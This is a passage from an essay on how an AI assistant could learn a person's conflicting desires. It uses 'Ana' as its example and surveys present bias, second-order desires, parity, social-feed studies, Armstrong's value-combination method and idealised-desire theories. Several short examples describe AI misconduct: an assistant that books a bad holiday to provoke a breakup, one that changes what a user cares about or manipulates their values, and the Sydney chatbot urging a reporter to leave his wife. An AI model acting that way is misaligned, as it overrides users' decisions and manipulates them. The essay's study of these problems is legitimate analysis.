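Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose desires are changing without any theory of which self should count. They add that their analysis understates the difficulty, because it assumes that developers care only about users' welfare. A company that earns money whenever Ana scrolls has a further reason to prefer the Ana who values scrolling at 12.

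## Desires that conflict within one person

Ana's assistant would have trouble serving her even if it never influenced her and her desires never changed. On a single Tuesday she wants to write, see her partner and look at her phone, but she has time to do only one properly.

A person can want incompatible things and still have consistent preferences. Suppose the first three evenings of writing in a week are worth 6, 5 and 2 to Ana, and the first three with her partner are worth 5, 4 and 3. If she has five free evenings, her best week has two evenings of writing and three with her partner. She would have liked another evening to write, but a utility function can still represent her preferences. Other conflicts are harder to handle because they leave a system with no consistent ranking, or with several that could each count as hers.

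### Plans that fail on the night

Suppose Ana gets 4 units of value from an evening of scrolling, all on that evening, and 6 from an evening of writing, all on the next day, when she rereads her pages. She counts anything later than today at half its value. On Monday, she values writing on Thursday at 3 and scrolling on Thursday at 2, so she plans to write. When Thursday comes, she values scrolling at its full 4 and writing still at 3, so she scrolls, and on Friday she wishes she had written.

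Economists call this present bias. Her tastes are the same on both days, but no single ranking of the two ways to spend Thursday fits both her plan and her choice. Watching her more closely doesn't settle which ranking to use, because she acts on both. If she locks her phone in a drawer on Monday and takes it out on Thursday, the first action supports one ranking and the second supports the other.

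### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have other desires. He compared two addicts who both crave a drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain, and feels defeated when the craving prevails. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire prevails.

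Frankfurt defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug but no second-order volition to act on the craving.

The unwilling addict and the wanton may take the drug equally often, so how often they take it may not tell them apart. Similarly, Ana's record fits both a preference for scrolling and a series of lapses. Second-order volitions therefore seem to be what a value learner needs, because they show which of her desires Ana sides with.

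The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have authority over the others. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought that a person could stop the regress by identifying decisively with one desire, which Watson found arbitrary. In practice, a system that always sided with second-order desires would also sometimes enforce other people's disapproval, if Byrnes is right that other people's approval affects which desires we disown.

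### Options that cannot be ranked

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the case to explain the small-improvement test. Suppose the student prefers neither option. If he considered them equal, any improvement to one would make him prefer it. But if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, he would probably still prefer neither. His preferences then violate the completeness axiom, because he neither ranks one option above the other nor considers them equal.

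Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student could foresee exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, so the difficulty isn't simply that he doesn't know which option is better. Most philosophers who work on the question agree, though a minority hold that such difficulty always comes from ignorance.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes options like these as on a par. They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and they are very different in kind but similar in overall value, as with becoming a doctor or an architect. Chang distinguishes parity from uncertainty and incomparability because in those two cases nothing about the options themselves rules out tossing a coin. When options are on a par, she thinks, how they compare never justifies a coin toss, though a person in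 a hurry might have some other reason for one. Wang is more accepting of coin tosses, which seem wrong for Sartre's student but perfectly acceptable for someone choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

Parity is hard to represent in any system that gives each option a score, since one score must be higher or the two must be equal. Some systems instead list every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang shows that this doesn't identify hard choices either, because preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list if one objective is having dessert.

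Choice data is also a very slow way to detect parity. Suppose Ana picks writing over her partner on half of the evenings when she considers only those two. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the two are worth the same to her, and raising the value of writing by 0.1 should raise the share of evenings she picks it to 52.5%. If the two are instead on a par, the share might stay at 50%. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would need about 3,100 evenings, or twelve years of Ana's free time, to tell these possibilities apart, so it would be quicker to ask her.

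Chang proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human when they meet one. She complains that current design makes no room for such choices. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang argued that AI design embeds two fundamental mistakes about human values. Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which AI systems she means or what goes wrong when they miss a hard choice, and that she offers nothing constructive. The last objection seems too harsh, given her proposal. But a self-driving car that chooses a path many times a second can't consult its passenger about each choice.

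In earlier work, Chang argued that people can resolve a choice between options on a par by committing to one of them, which gives them a reason they did not have before. If she is right, more data would not help the assistant find out how Ana ranks her novel and her partner, because no ranking exists until she commits.

### Evidence from social media feeds

Social media feeds are a good place to look for a gap between what people choose and what they want on reflection. The ranking algorithms learn mostly from what people do, and researchers can ask the same people what they want to see.

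*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. A kind host refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper models a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and after each item it keeps the user scrolling with probability p. The long-run self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the impulsive self does not keep the user scrolling.

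The long-run self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. This gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected benefit to the long-run self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the long-run self wanted, and the second covers the items viewed after it wanted no more. Here are some results with v = 2 and W = 1.

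| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If p rises to 10/11 while q stays at 0.9, the user also views 20 items but gets no benefit. The same session length can therefore bring the user a large benefit or none. If p rises any further, the long-run self stops opening the app. Engagement therefore climbs steadily as p rises and then collapses, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p and maximises session length, the user's benefit is always zero.

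The platform's only goal in this model is its users' welfare, so the harm comes entirely from trusting their behaviour as a guide to it. Engagement isn't always misleading, since a host can safely refill a bowl of salad when guests keep eating from it. The model also assumes that the long-run self's preferences are the real ones. Most people would probably agree about crisps, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and no record of sessions could establish it.

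The gap is smaller and more uneven in real feeds. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

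Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that this feed matched people's behavior better than their stated preferences, particularly in politics. The overall result does not support the stronger claim that such feeds mostly show people things they would rather not see.

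Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered wishes can therefore be one-sided too. The pool held only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

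In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the users' answers to a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) and negatively with the values that the algorithm amplified (−0.15). The correlation with amplified values was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

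People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values, probably because people sometimes reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A person's actions can differ greatly in how well they reflect what the person values, so a value-learning system that adds them up needs to distinguish between them. Epstein and colleagues had usable engagement data from only 149 people and did not test experimentally whether arguing explains the pattern in replies.

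Two further studies let people shape the feed themselves. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) finds that the news feeds young adults put together were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. Their feeds contained about as much from across the political spectrum, which fits poorly with the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found. In a field study of *Compass* (2026), a system that adjusts a video feed to users' reflections on what they watch, users saw more of what they had asked for and spent a larger share of their time watching it. Some of that increase must come from having more of it in the feed, but the result still suggests that what Ana does on her phone depends partly on what the phone offers, and that her behaviour could move closer to her wishes if the feed did.

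### Three readings of "what Ana wants"

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that defining alignment as doing what a person wants leaves out the person's structure. They describe a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that combines the parts' wishes into action. "What the person wants" could then mean any of three things:

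- What the mechanism produces. For Ana, that is two evenings of writing and three on her phone.
- What the parts want. One part wants five evenings of writing, another wants five on the phone, and another wants her partner.
- What a better mechanism would produce, one that leaves no way to satisfy one part more without satisfying another less. If the part that likes scrolling is content after half an hour, such a mechanism would give Ana most of every evening for something else.

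Ana is not aligned with herself by most definitions of alignment. Kulveit and Hadshar think researchers usually accept that people have such inner conflicts, but assume that researchers can deal with them later or that an aligned AI will know what to do. But any system that acts for a person already handles these conflicts in some way, and each way has its own dangers.

A system that follows the outcome of a person's conflicting desires neglects the desires that usually lose. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them get more work done. Friends, family, sport and art all compete with work for attention, so an obedient assistant could succeed by making the person care less about them.

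A system that serves a person's conflicting parts directly may override decisions the person has made. In another of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, someone asks an assistant for help planning a holiday with a partner. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner debate and concludes that the person would eventually want to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

A third approach is to train a large model to represent everything about the person and then make it more capable. The wishes of some parts of the person may be easier for the model to represent than others, and could dominate for that reason alone. Kulveit and Hadshar worry that the result would depend more on the training process than on what the person originally wanted.

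Conflicting desires also make it easy to call a system's behaviour aligned after the fact. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably did not want this as a husband, but he wanted a shocking story as a reporter, and Sydney's behaviour could be called aligned because it gave him one.

A reader of the argument suggested that AI systems should follow instructions and avoid damage instead of inferring what people want, arguing that damage is simpler to define than human values. Another reader doubted this because people disagree about whether some kinds of surgery harm or improve a body. Following instructions also doesn't resolve the conflict, because if Ana gives instructions on Monday and cancels them on Thursday, she is entitled to be obeyed both times.

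### Armstrong's method for combining a person's values

A more ambitious response is to specify how to combine the conflicting desires. Armstrong's *Resolving human values completely and adequately* (2018) proposes a way to turn one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. He wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, because he thinks elegant solutions, such as counting only pleasure, leave out most of what people care about.

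1. List the statements of value that the person might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". Give each a weight of zero or more for how strongly the person holds it.
2. Record how far each value endorses each reward, from −1 to 1. A reward here is something the system could promote, such as bacon or slimness. Multiply each endorsement by the weight of the value behind it, and add up the results to get the weight of the reward.
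3. Let negative endorsements reduce a reward's weight to zero but no further. Someone who thinks "I'm not worried about my weight" wants slimness to count for less, but doesn't want to be fat.
4. Replace the person's present weights with the ones they would have, on average, in futures where they had thought about the matter without the system steering them.
5. Let values endorse or reject other values. Two values can refer to each other, so put all the values in some order and adjust each one's weight only by the values before it. Repeat for every possible order and take the average.
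6. Let the person's views about the method itself change the method.

The system then maximises the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose Ana's liking for scrolling has a weight of 0.5 and fully endorses scrolling. Her wish to waste less time has a weight of 0.6 and endorses scrolling at −0.5. Scrolling then gets a weight of

0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.2.

If writing has a weight of 0.3 and each evening yields one unit of whichever reward it is spent on, the system will favour writing on every free evening.

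But this calculation treats the wish as a judgement on scrolling itself. Ana might instead disapprove of her liking for scrolling. That liking is a value, so step 5 would apply. If the wish comes first in the order, her liking falls to 0.2. If the liking comes first, no earlier value can adjust it and it stays at 0.5. The average, 0.35, is more than 0.3, so the system will favour scrolling on every free evening. Its choice therefore depends on whether Ana objects to scrolling or to liking it, which she has probably never asked herself.

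Several other steps contain choices that the designer could have made differently.

| The method's choice | Scrolling's weight | A different choice | Scrolling's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the wish as being about scrolling | 0.2 | Treat it as being about her liking for scrolling | 0.35 |
| Average over all orders, if the wish is about her liking | 0.35 | Always start with the wish | 0.2 |
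| Stop at zero, if the wish endorsed scrolling at −1 | 0 | Allow negative weights | −0.1, so the system works to prevent scrolling |
| Use considered weights, if her wish would fade to 0.2 on reflection | 0.4 | Use today's weights | 0.2 |

Some of these alternatives have been proposed. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a later version of the method, which sorts preferences by level and combines them from the top down. This amounts to always starting with the wish. Averaging over all orders also takes a lot of computation. Ten values can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so a system would have to approximate the average for most people.

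The most important choice is implicit in step 4, where the weight depends on which futures the system counts and how likely it considers each one. In Armstrong's example, a person has never thought about liposuction. They would turn against it if the description began by saying that lazy people use it to cheat, but would favour it if the description began by saying that efficient people use it to optimise. Armstrong calls the definition of these futures vitally important but does not settle it. He also suggests discounting later opinions by a factor of 0.999 a day, so that what Ana would think in two years counts about half as much as what she thinks now, though nothing about Ana supports that number over another.

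When a reader asked for the reasons behind the method's details, Armstrong said that not all of these details had deep philosophical justifications. He was relying on people's own views about their values to correct the method, which is the purpose of step 6. This helps only people who have such views, and he doubts that many do. The method also needs an initial version before anyone's views can change it.

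Armstrong describes cases that the method handles badly. Suppose a value will have a weight of either 0 or 10 in the future, with equal probability. The system uses 5, and the person ends up disagreeing with it whatever happens. It could avoid the disagreement by manipulating the person towards 5. Some people would also reject any account of their values that a machine gave them, simply because a machine gave it. (Whether the person's acceptance should decide the matter is a separate question.)

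Another reader imagined John, whose behaviour comes from a random generator that makes him sleep, collect flowers or kill cats. John has no values, but nobody knows this. Armstrong replied that the system would apply the assumptions that people share about one another, have difficulty interpreting John, and probably treat him as a very strange human. The method would then return a reward function even for John, so the fact that it returns one is no evidence that a person has values.

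### Whether the conflict has to be removed

Armstrong wants a single function partly because he expects events to push any agent without one towards having one. The usual argument for this is the money pump, which cost the stamp collector thirty cents. Someone who merely can't rank some options is less able to resist a money pump than one might expect.

Suppose Ana has booked a desk in a quiet library for Saturday. She would rather write there than at home, but she can't rank either against dinner with her partner. A friend asks for the desk, and since Ana has no preference between the library and dinner, she gives it up and plans dinner. Later she cancels dinner to write at home, since she has no preference between those two either. She ends up in her noisy flat, although she always preferred the library. Unlike the stamp collector, she did not have to make these exchanges, but her preferences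 allowed them.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a system can have gaps in its preferences and still be safe from such losses. His model is a committee in which every member has a utility function and can veto any change. In Ana's case, the part of her that wants to write would veto swapping the library for dinner, so she would keep the desk. If she had started with dinner planned, the part that wants to be with her partner would have vetoed the library. No single utility function describes this committee, because its choice depends on where it starts. But it never accepts a series of changes that leaves every member worse off. Similarly, traders in a market exchange goods only when both sides agree, and the market need not have a utility function.

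Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued the other side in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). A committee that requires unanimity turns down many good deals. Suppose that each week Ana gets one of two kinds of offer, with equal probability. If she went on a writing retreat, her writing part would gain 5 and her partner part would lose 1. A weekend away with her partner would do the reverse. One part vetoes each offer, so neither gains anything. If the parts agreed in advance to accept both kinds, each could expect to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 a week. Once they have made enough agreements like this, the committee behaves as though it were maximising a single weighted sum. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps in preferences tend to close in any system whose parts can make binding agreements.

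The argument is convincing for companies and perhaps for AI systems, but less so for Ana, whose parts are bad at keeping agreements. Her plan on Monday to write on Thursday is such an agreement, and it fails every week. An assistant could enforce it by locking her phone, but it would then be closing the gap for her, and someone would have to choose the terms. The example also assumes that each part's gains and losses can be expressed as numbers. If the retreat and the weekend are on a par in Chang's sense, there may be no fact about which terms are right.

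AI safety researchers often say that certain theorems prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others it could have chosen. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not show that people who violate the completeness axiom lose anything.

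A money pump would have to supply the missing step, but Thornley offers a simple defence against it. A person can adopt the rule of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Ana may then give up the library for dinner, but after that she may not swap dinner for writing at home. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, because it restricts her only when she has no preference between the options in front of her.

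Defenders of the money pump reply that a rational person should look only at the options still available, and the library desk is no longer one of them. But it is hard to see why Ana should accept that principle if following it exposes her to the loss. Thornley's rule doesn't fully answer Wentworth and Lorell, since a person can avoid every money pump and still miss good deals. It does show that Ana might want to pursue those deals, and that she can protect herself from exploitation without becoming a utility maximiser.

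To follow the rule, an assistant would need to remember what Ana has turned down, which is much easier than working out how much she values her novel relative to her partner.

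## Which of a person's desires count

Thornley's rule would protect Ana from exploitation, but it gives her assistant no reason to favour her novel over her phone. The assistant also needs a view about which of her desires matter. Philosophers have long debated that question in the theory of well-being, which is about how good a life is for the person living it.

Subjectivists think that something is good for a person because the person has the right kind of desire for it, as Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). On this view, writing is good for Ana because she wants to write. Other philosophers accept that people often want what is good for them, but think they want it because they can see that it is good. If subjectivists are right, a system that fully understood Ana's desires would need no separate theory of what makes a life good. It would still have to identify which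 desires are of the right kind, and subjectivists disagree about that.

### Desires as people have them

The simplest answer is to count the desires a person actually has. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends a theory on which every satisfied desire is good for the person and every frustrated one is bad, in proportion to the desire's intensity. The value of a life is the sum of these goods and bads. The theory counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake, and only if the person still wants the thing when they get it.

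Critics object that people often want things that are bad for them. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Heathwood replies that quenching his thirst would do him some good, but the illness would frustrate many of his other desires. If quenching his thirst is worth 5, staying thirsty is worth −5 and the illness is worth −60, drinking comes to 5 − 60 = −55 and waiting comes to −5. By this theory, waiting is better for him, regardless of what he would want if he knew about the pollution.

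The theory can also rank writing above scrolling on her phone for Ana. Suppose an evening of scrolling satisfies a desire of intensity 4 and frustrates her desire to write, which has an intensity of 6. Scrolling then scores 4 − 6 = −2, while writing scores 6 − 4 = 2.

Some desires come from advertising. A man who watches late-night television may come to crave a vacuum cleaner attachment that cuts hair. He will often have lost interest by the time it arrives, in which case getting it does him no good. But if he can afford it and is delighted with it, Heathwood thinks it benefits him and that denying this would be paternalistic. The same reasoning implies that if an assistant nudges Ana into loving her phone and she stays satisfied, her evenings of scrolling count fully toward her well-being.

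Heathwood has another reason to suspect that the simple theory is false. In an example of Parfit's, you meet a sick stranger on a train, hope that he recovers, and never hear of him again. If he recovers while you still want him to, the theory implies that your life has gone better, which is hard to believe.

### Being disposed to act and being attracted

The sums for Ana depend on what "intensity" means. If her stronger desire is whichever one she acts on, her desire to scroll was stronger on three evenings out of five.

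In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) separates two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anything they do voluntarily is something they wanted to do. In the other sense, people want what they are genuinely attracted to, meaning it appeals to them and they view it with some enthusiasm. He argues that only desires in this second sense matter for well-being.

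His main example is the last slice of a pizza. You crave it, but you tell your friend that you are full and let her have it. You still crave it all evening, but you don't regret your choice. In the behavioural sense you got what you most wanted, which would mean that you acted in your own interest. Most people would say that you made a small sacrifice. If only attraction counts, they are right, because the slice was what appealed to you. Generosity can still be in your interest if you enjoy seeing your friend eat, or would have felt guilty about eating the slice.

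Several other cases support the distinction:

- The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He could not see how this gave him any reason to turn on radios.
- A smoker spends a month resisting cigarettes. Every day he does what he most wants to do, which is not to smoke, yet it is a miserable month that he would never want to repeat.
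- Lois, on a visit to a museum, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than almost any other she has that day, but having it satisfied does nothing for her.

These cases are awkward for value learning because choices mainly reveal desires in the behavioural sense. Heathwood notes that economists have favoured that sense partly because it makes well-being measurable, which is no evidence that it is the right one. Ana may pick up her phone much as Quinn turns on radios, in which case her three evenings of scrolling show very little about what is good for her. She may also write only because she thinks a serious person should, even though the work itself doesn't appeal to her. In that case, her assistant would do her little good by protecting her writing time. To find out, it could ask her which evenings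 she looks forward to, though it would have to interpret her answers as carefully as any other statement.

### Desires under better conditions

Ignorance can affect what a person wants. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Such cases lead many subjectivists to count idealised desires, the ones a person would have under improved conditions.

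Heathwood could reply that the marriage would frustrate the woman's later desires, and that the pineapple would satisfy a desire the other person had while eating it. The two approaches differ more clearly when someone's desires change. If nudging made Ana love her phone intensely enough, the sum of her satisfied desires would favour nudging. But if she knew what both lives would be like, she might still prefer to write.

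The best-known proposals differ in what they improve and which attitude they then consult.

| Philosopher | Improved conditions | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Sidgwick | A perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what getting the thing would be like | What the person would then desire |
| Richard Brandt | Repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy | The desires that survive |
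| Peter Railton | Full and vivid information, with no errors of reasoning | What the informed person would want their actual self to want |
| David Lewis | Full and accurate imagination of the thing | What the person would then want to want |

Loeb (1995) classes both Brandt's and Railton's proposals as full-information theories, a popular family. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt asks for less information than Sidgwick and Railton do, since he requires only established facts.

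Railton's version adds a step. According to *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his book in Metapsychology, he imagines giving a person, A, complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. The resulting person, A+, then says what A+ would want A to want. An Ana+ who knew every sentence of the finished novel might be too bored to write it, but she could still want Ana, who doesn't know how it ends, to write it.

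In another of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill because he is dehydrated, and wants a glass of milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, so Lonnie+ would want him to want something else. This is a convincing case for idealisation, but an easy one, because Lonnie wants to feel better and is wrong only about how. Ana wants to write for its own sake, so correcting her beliefs about means would not change that desire.

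### What full information would involve

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that the same facts can be presented in different ways, which can move a person differently. The professor could study a table of temperatures, look at photographs of the beach or listen to a friend who moved there. All three could be accurate and vivid, yet he might accept the job after one and decline it after another. The same problem arises in Armstrong's case of liposuction, where a person's verdict depends on the opening words of the description.

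A designer could show the professor every presentation, but would then have to choose an order and decide how long to spend on each. Sobel's later work suggests a better reply. The information is meant to show people what an option would really be like, so a designer can reject presentations that give a false impression. This works well for the weather in Los Angeles, but it gives a designer no basis for choosing whether to present the move to the professor as abandoning his colleagues or as starting afresh, because both descriptions are true.

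A second objection concerns comparing whole lives. Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts because they rely on the advice of a self who knows what each of the person's possible lives would be like. Sobel had objected that nobody could know this, and gave the example of first kisses. Someone who has been through many possible first kisses cannot experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Similarly, an advisor who had lived as a famous novelist could not also know how it would feel to Ana to publish her first story.

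The advisor could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. But what a life is like depends on the character and outlook of the person living it, as Rosati stressed. An advisor who remembered thousands of lives would have a different outlook from the person living any one of them, and it is unclear why an advisor with that outlook should decide which life is best for Ana.

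In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) raises two more problems for theories that define a person's ideal life in this way. A fully informed person might choose differently at 18, 50 and 85, because age changes people's tastes as well as their knowledge. And even if the procedure finds the best life, the second-best may be nothing like it, so a system could not measure how well Ana is doing by how closely her life resembles the ideal one.

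He proposes counting a person's values instead, meaning the things they care about for their own sake and identify with over time. It is good for people to realise these values through their own activity. This would favour Ana's novel over her phone without needing a fully informed advisor, and it would also give her a reason not to let the assistant write the book for her.

### The idealised self as a stranger

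In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) takes the demand for full information literally. No human brain could hold it all, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. Galaxy Joe explains that the patterns are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that no human could understand their appeal. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

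Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down their dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Few people would say yes, and it is hard to say why humans should be different.

Railton's extra step is meant to keep the advice relevant to the actual person. It removes the worry that A+ has outgrown A's pleasures, but it doesn't rule out galaxy Joe sincerely wanting Carlsmith to want the machines. Sobel also replies that advice can suit someone without matching their present desires. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd for them to refuse the information because it might change what they want. But visitors consult people who are likely to share their tastes, and they can check the advice by eating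 the meal.

Less extreme idealisation may be more trustworthy. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere and has unlimited time and patience but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost partly because he can understand it. One reader of the essay proposed improving oneself in small steps, approving each step before taking it. For Ana, the first step might be a week's rest and an honest account of what novelists earn. The early steps are the easiest to defend, and the reader granted that the later ones raise hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best.

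### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no good reason to look beyond actual desires. Repairing a watch makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if things are good for Ana because she desires them, it is unclear what correcting her desires could achieve. Enoch suspected that idealisers start with answers they already believe and adjust the ideal conditions until they get those answers.

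Sobel replies with an ice cream test. Researchers who want to find out which flavour a woman likes best might make sure she is equally hungry each time, have her clean her palate between flavours and vary the order. They can see why these precautions help without knowing her favourite in advance, because each gives her a more accurate idea of how the flavours taste. Idealisation likewise gives a person a more accurate idea of whole options. On this view, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is in a sense a desire for the imagined thing.

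This is a good answer to Enoch, because it justifies giving people information without assuming any particular view of what is good for them, but it justifies little else. Ana already knows what an evening of writing and an evening of scrolling are like, and her desires still conflict. Carlsmith lists eight kinds of error that idealisation might correct, and finds that only one is clearly a mistake about how to get what one wants. In that case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In another, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. More facts about the colleague may not settle which of Harriet's desires should take priority. Sobel still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available, but he does not claim to have solved the older problem of comparing lives.

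### Whether reasoning leads everyone to the same desires

The choice of idealising procedure would matter less if all good procedures gave the same result. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, reasons well, and has made their desires coherent and unified. Smith claims that fully rational people would all want the same thing done in the same circumstances, and that otherwise no such reasons would exist. He finds some support for this convergence in how argument has helped produce agreement about slavery and democracy.

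Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) rejects convergence. The title refers to Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Many philosophers think he has a reason to avoid the agony regardless of what he cares about, and so they reject subjectivism.

Street replies that we must first imagine the man as fully informed and perfectly consistent, with no dread of Tuesday on the Monday before. Such a person would be so unlike the people we know that we should be less confident he is making a mistake. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. Reasoning can make their attitudes consistent, but it has to start from the attitudes they already have, which are contingent. What matters to an agent therefore ultimately depends on the attitudes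 that agent started with.

Street accepts the unpleasant conclusion that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wanted above all to make others suffer, would have reason to do so. She adds that everyone else would have excellent reason to stop him. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who bases value on idealised attitudes must accept some cases of this kind, such as a coherent person who wants only to eat bricks.

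Smith's evidence seems too weak for his conclusion. The people who came to agree about slavery shared a biology and much of their culture, so their agreement shows little about what all rational beings would want. But Street's eccentrics are imaginary, so they also show little about how far apart real people would end up. If Smith is right, a system that reasons well enough could work out what Ana has reason to do without knowing much about her desires. If Street is right, the system has to start from her desires, including the wish she owes to her teacher.

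### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an idealising procedure designed for a machine to carry out. He distinguishes people's decisions from their volition, which is what they really want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone following his volition rather than his decision would give him box B.

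The procedure predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky proposed it for humanity as a whole, but it has to make this prediction for individuals first. For Ana, knowing more might mean knowing how her novel would turn out. If she were more like the person she wishes she were, her phone would probably influence her less.

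Yudkowsky named three of the difficulties he expected. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated wishes to their present self, and galaxy Joe's wishes are very distant. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes, and "muddle" is how far the wishes contradict one another. The machine is supposed to act only where the wishes are clear and consistent.

The order in which someone hears arguments could greatly change what they end up wanting. Suppose Ana starts out caring equally about writing and her partner, with a weight of 0.5 on each. One argument, about art, moves her halfway from wherever she is towards caring only about writing. Another, about love, moves her halfway towards caring only about her partner.

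| Order | Weight on writing | She ends up favouring |
|---|---|---|
| Art, then love | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375 | Her partner |
| Love, then art | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625 | Writing |

More reflection doesn't help. Even if she heard the two arguments in turn for a thousand years, the weight she gives to writing would keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Her mood could have a similar effect by influencing which argument she trusts.

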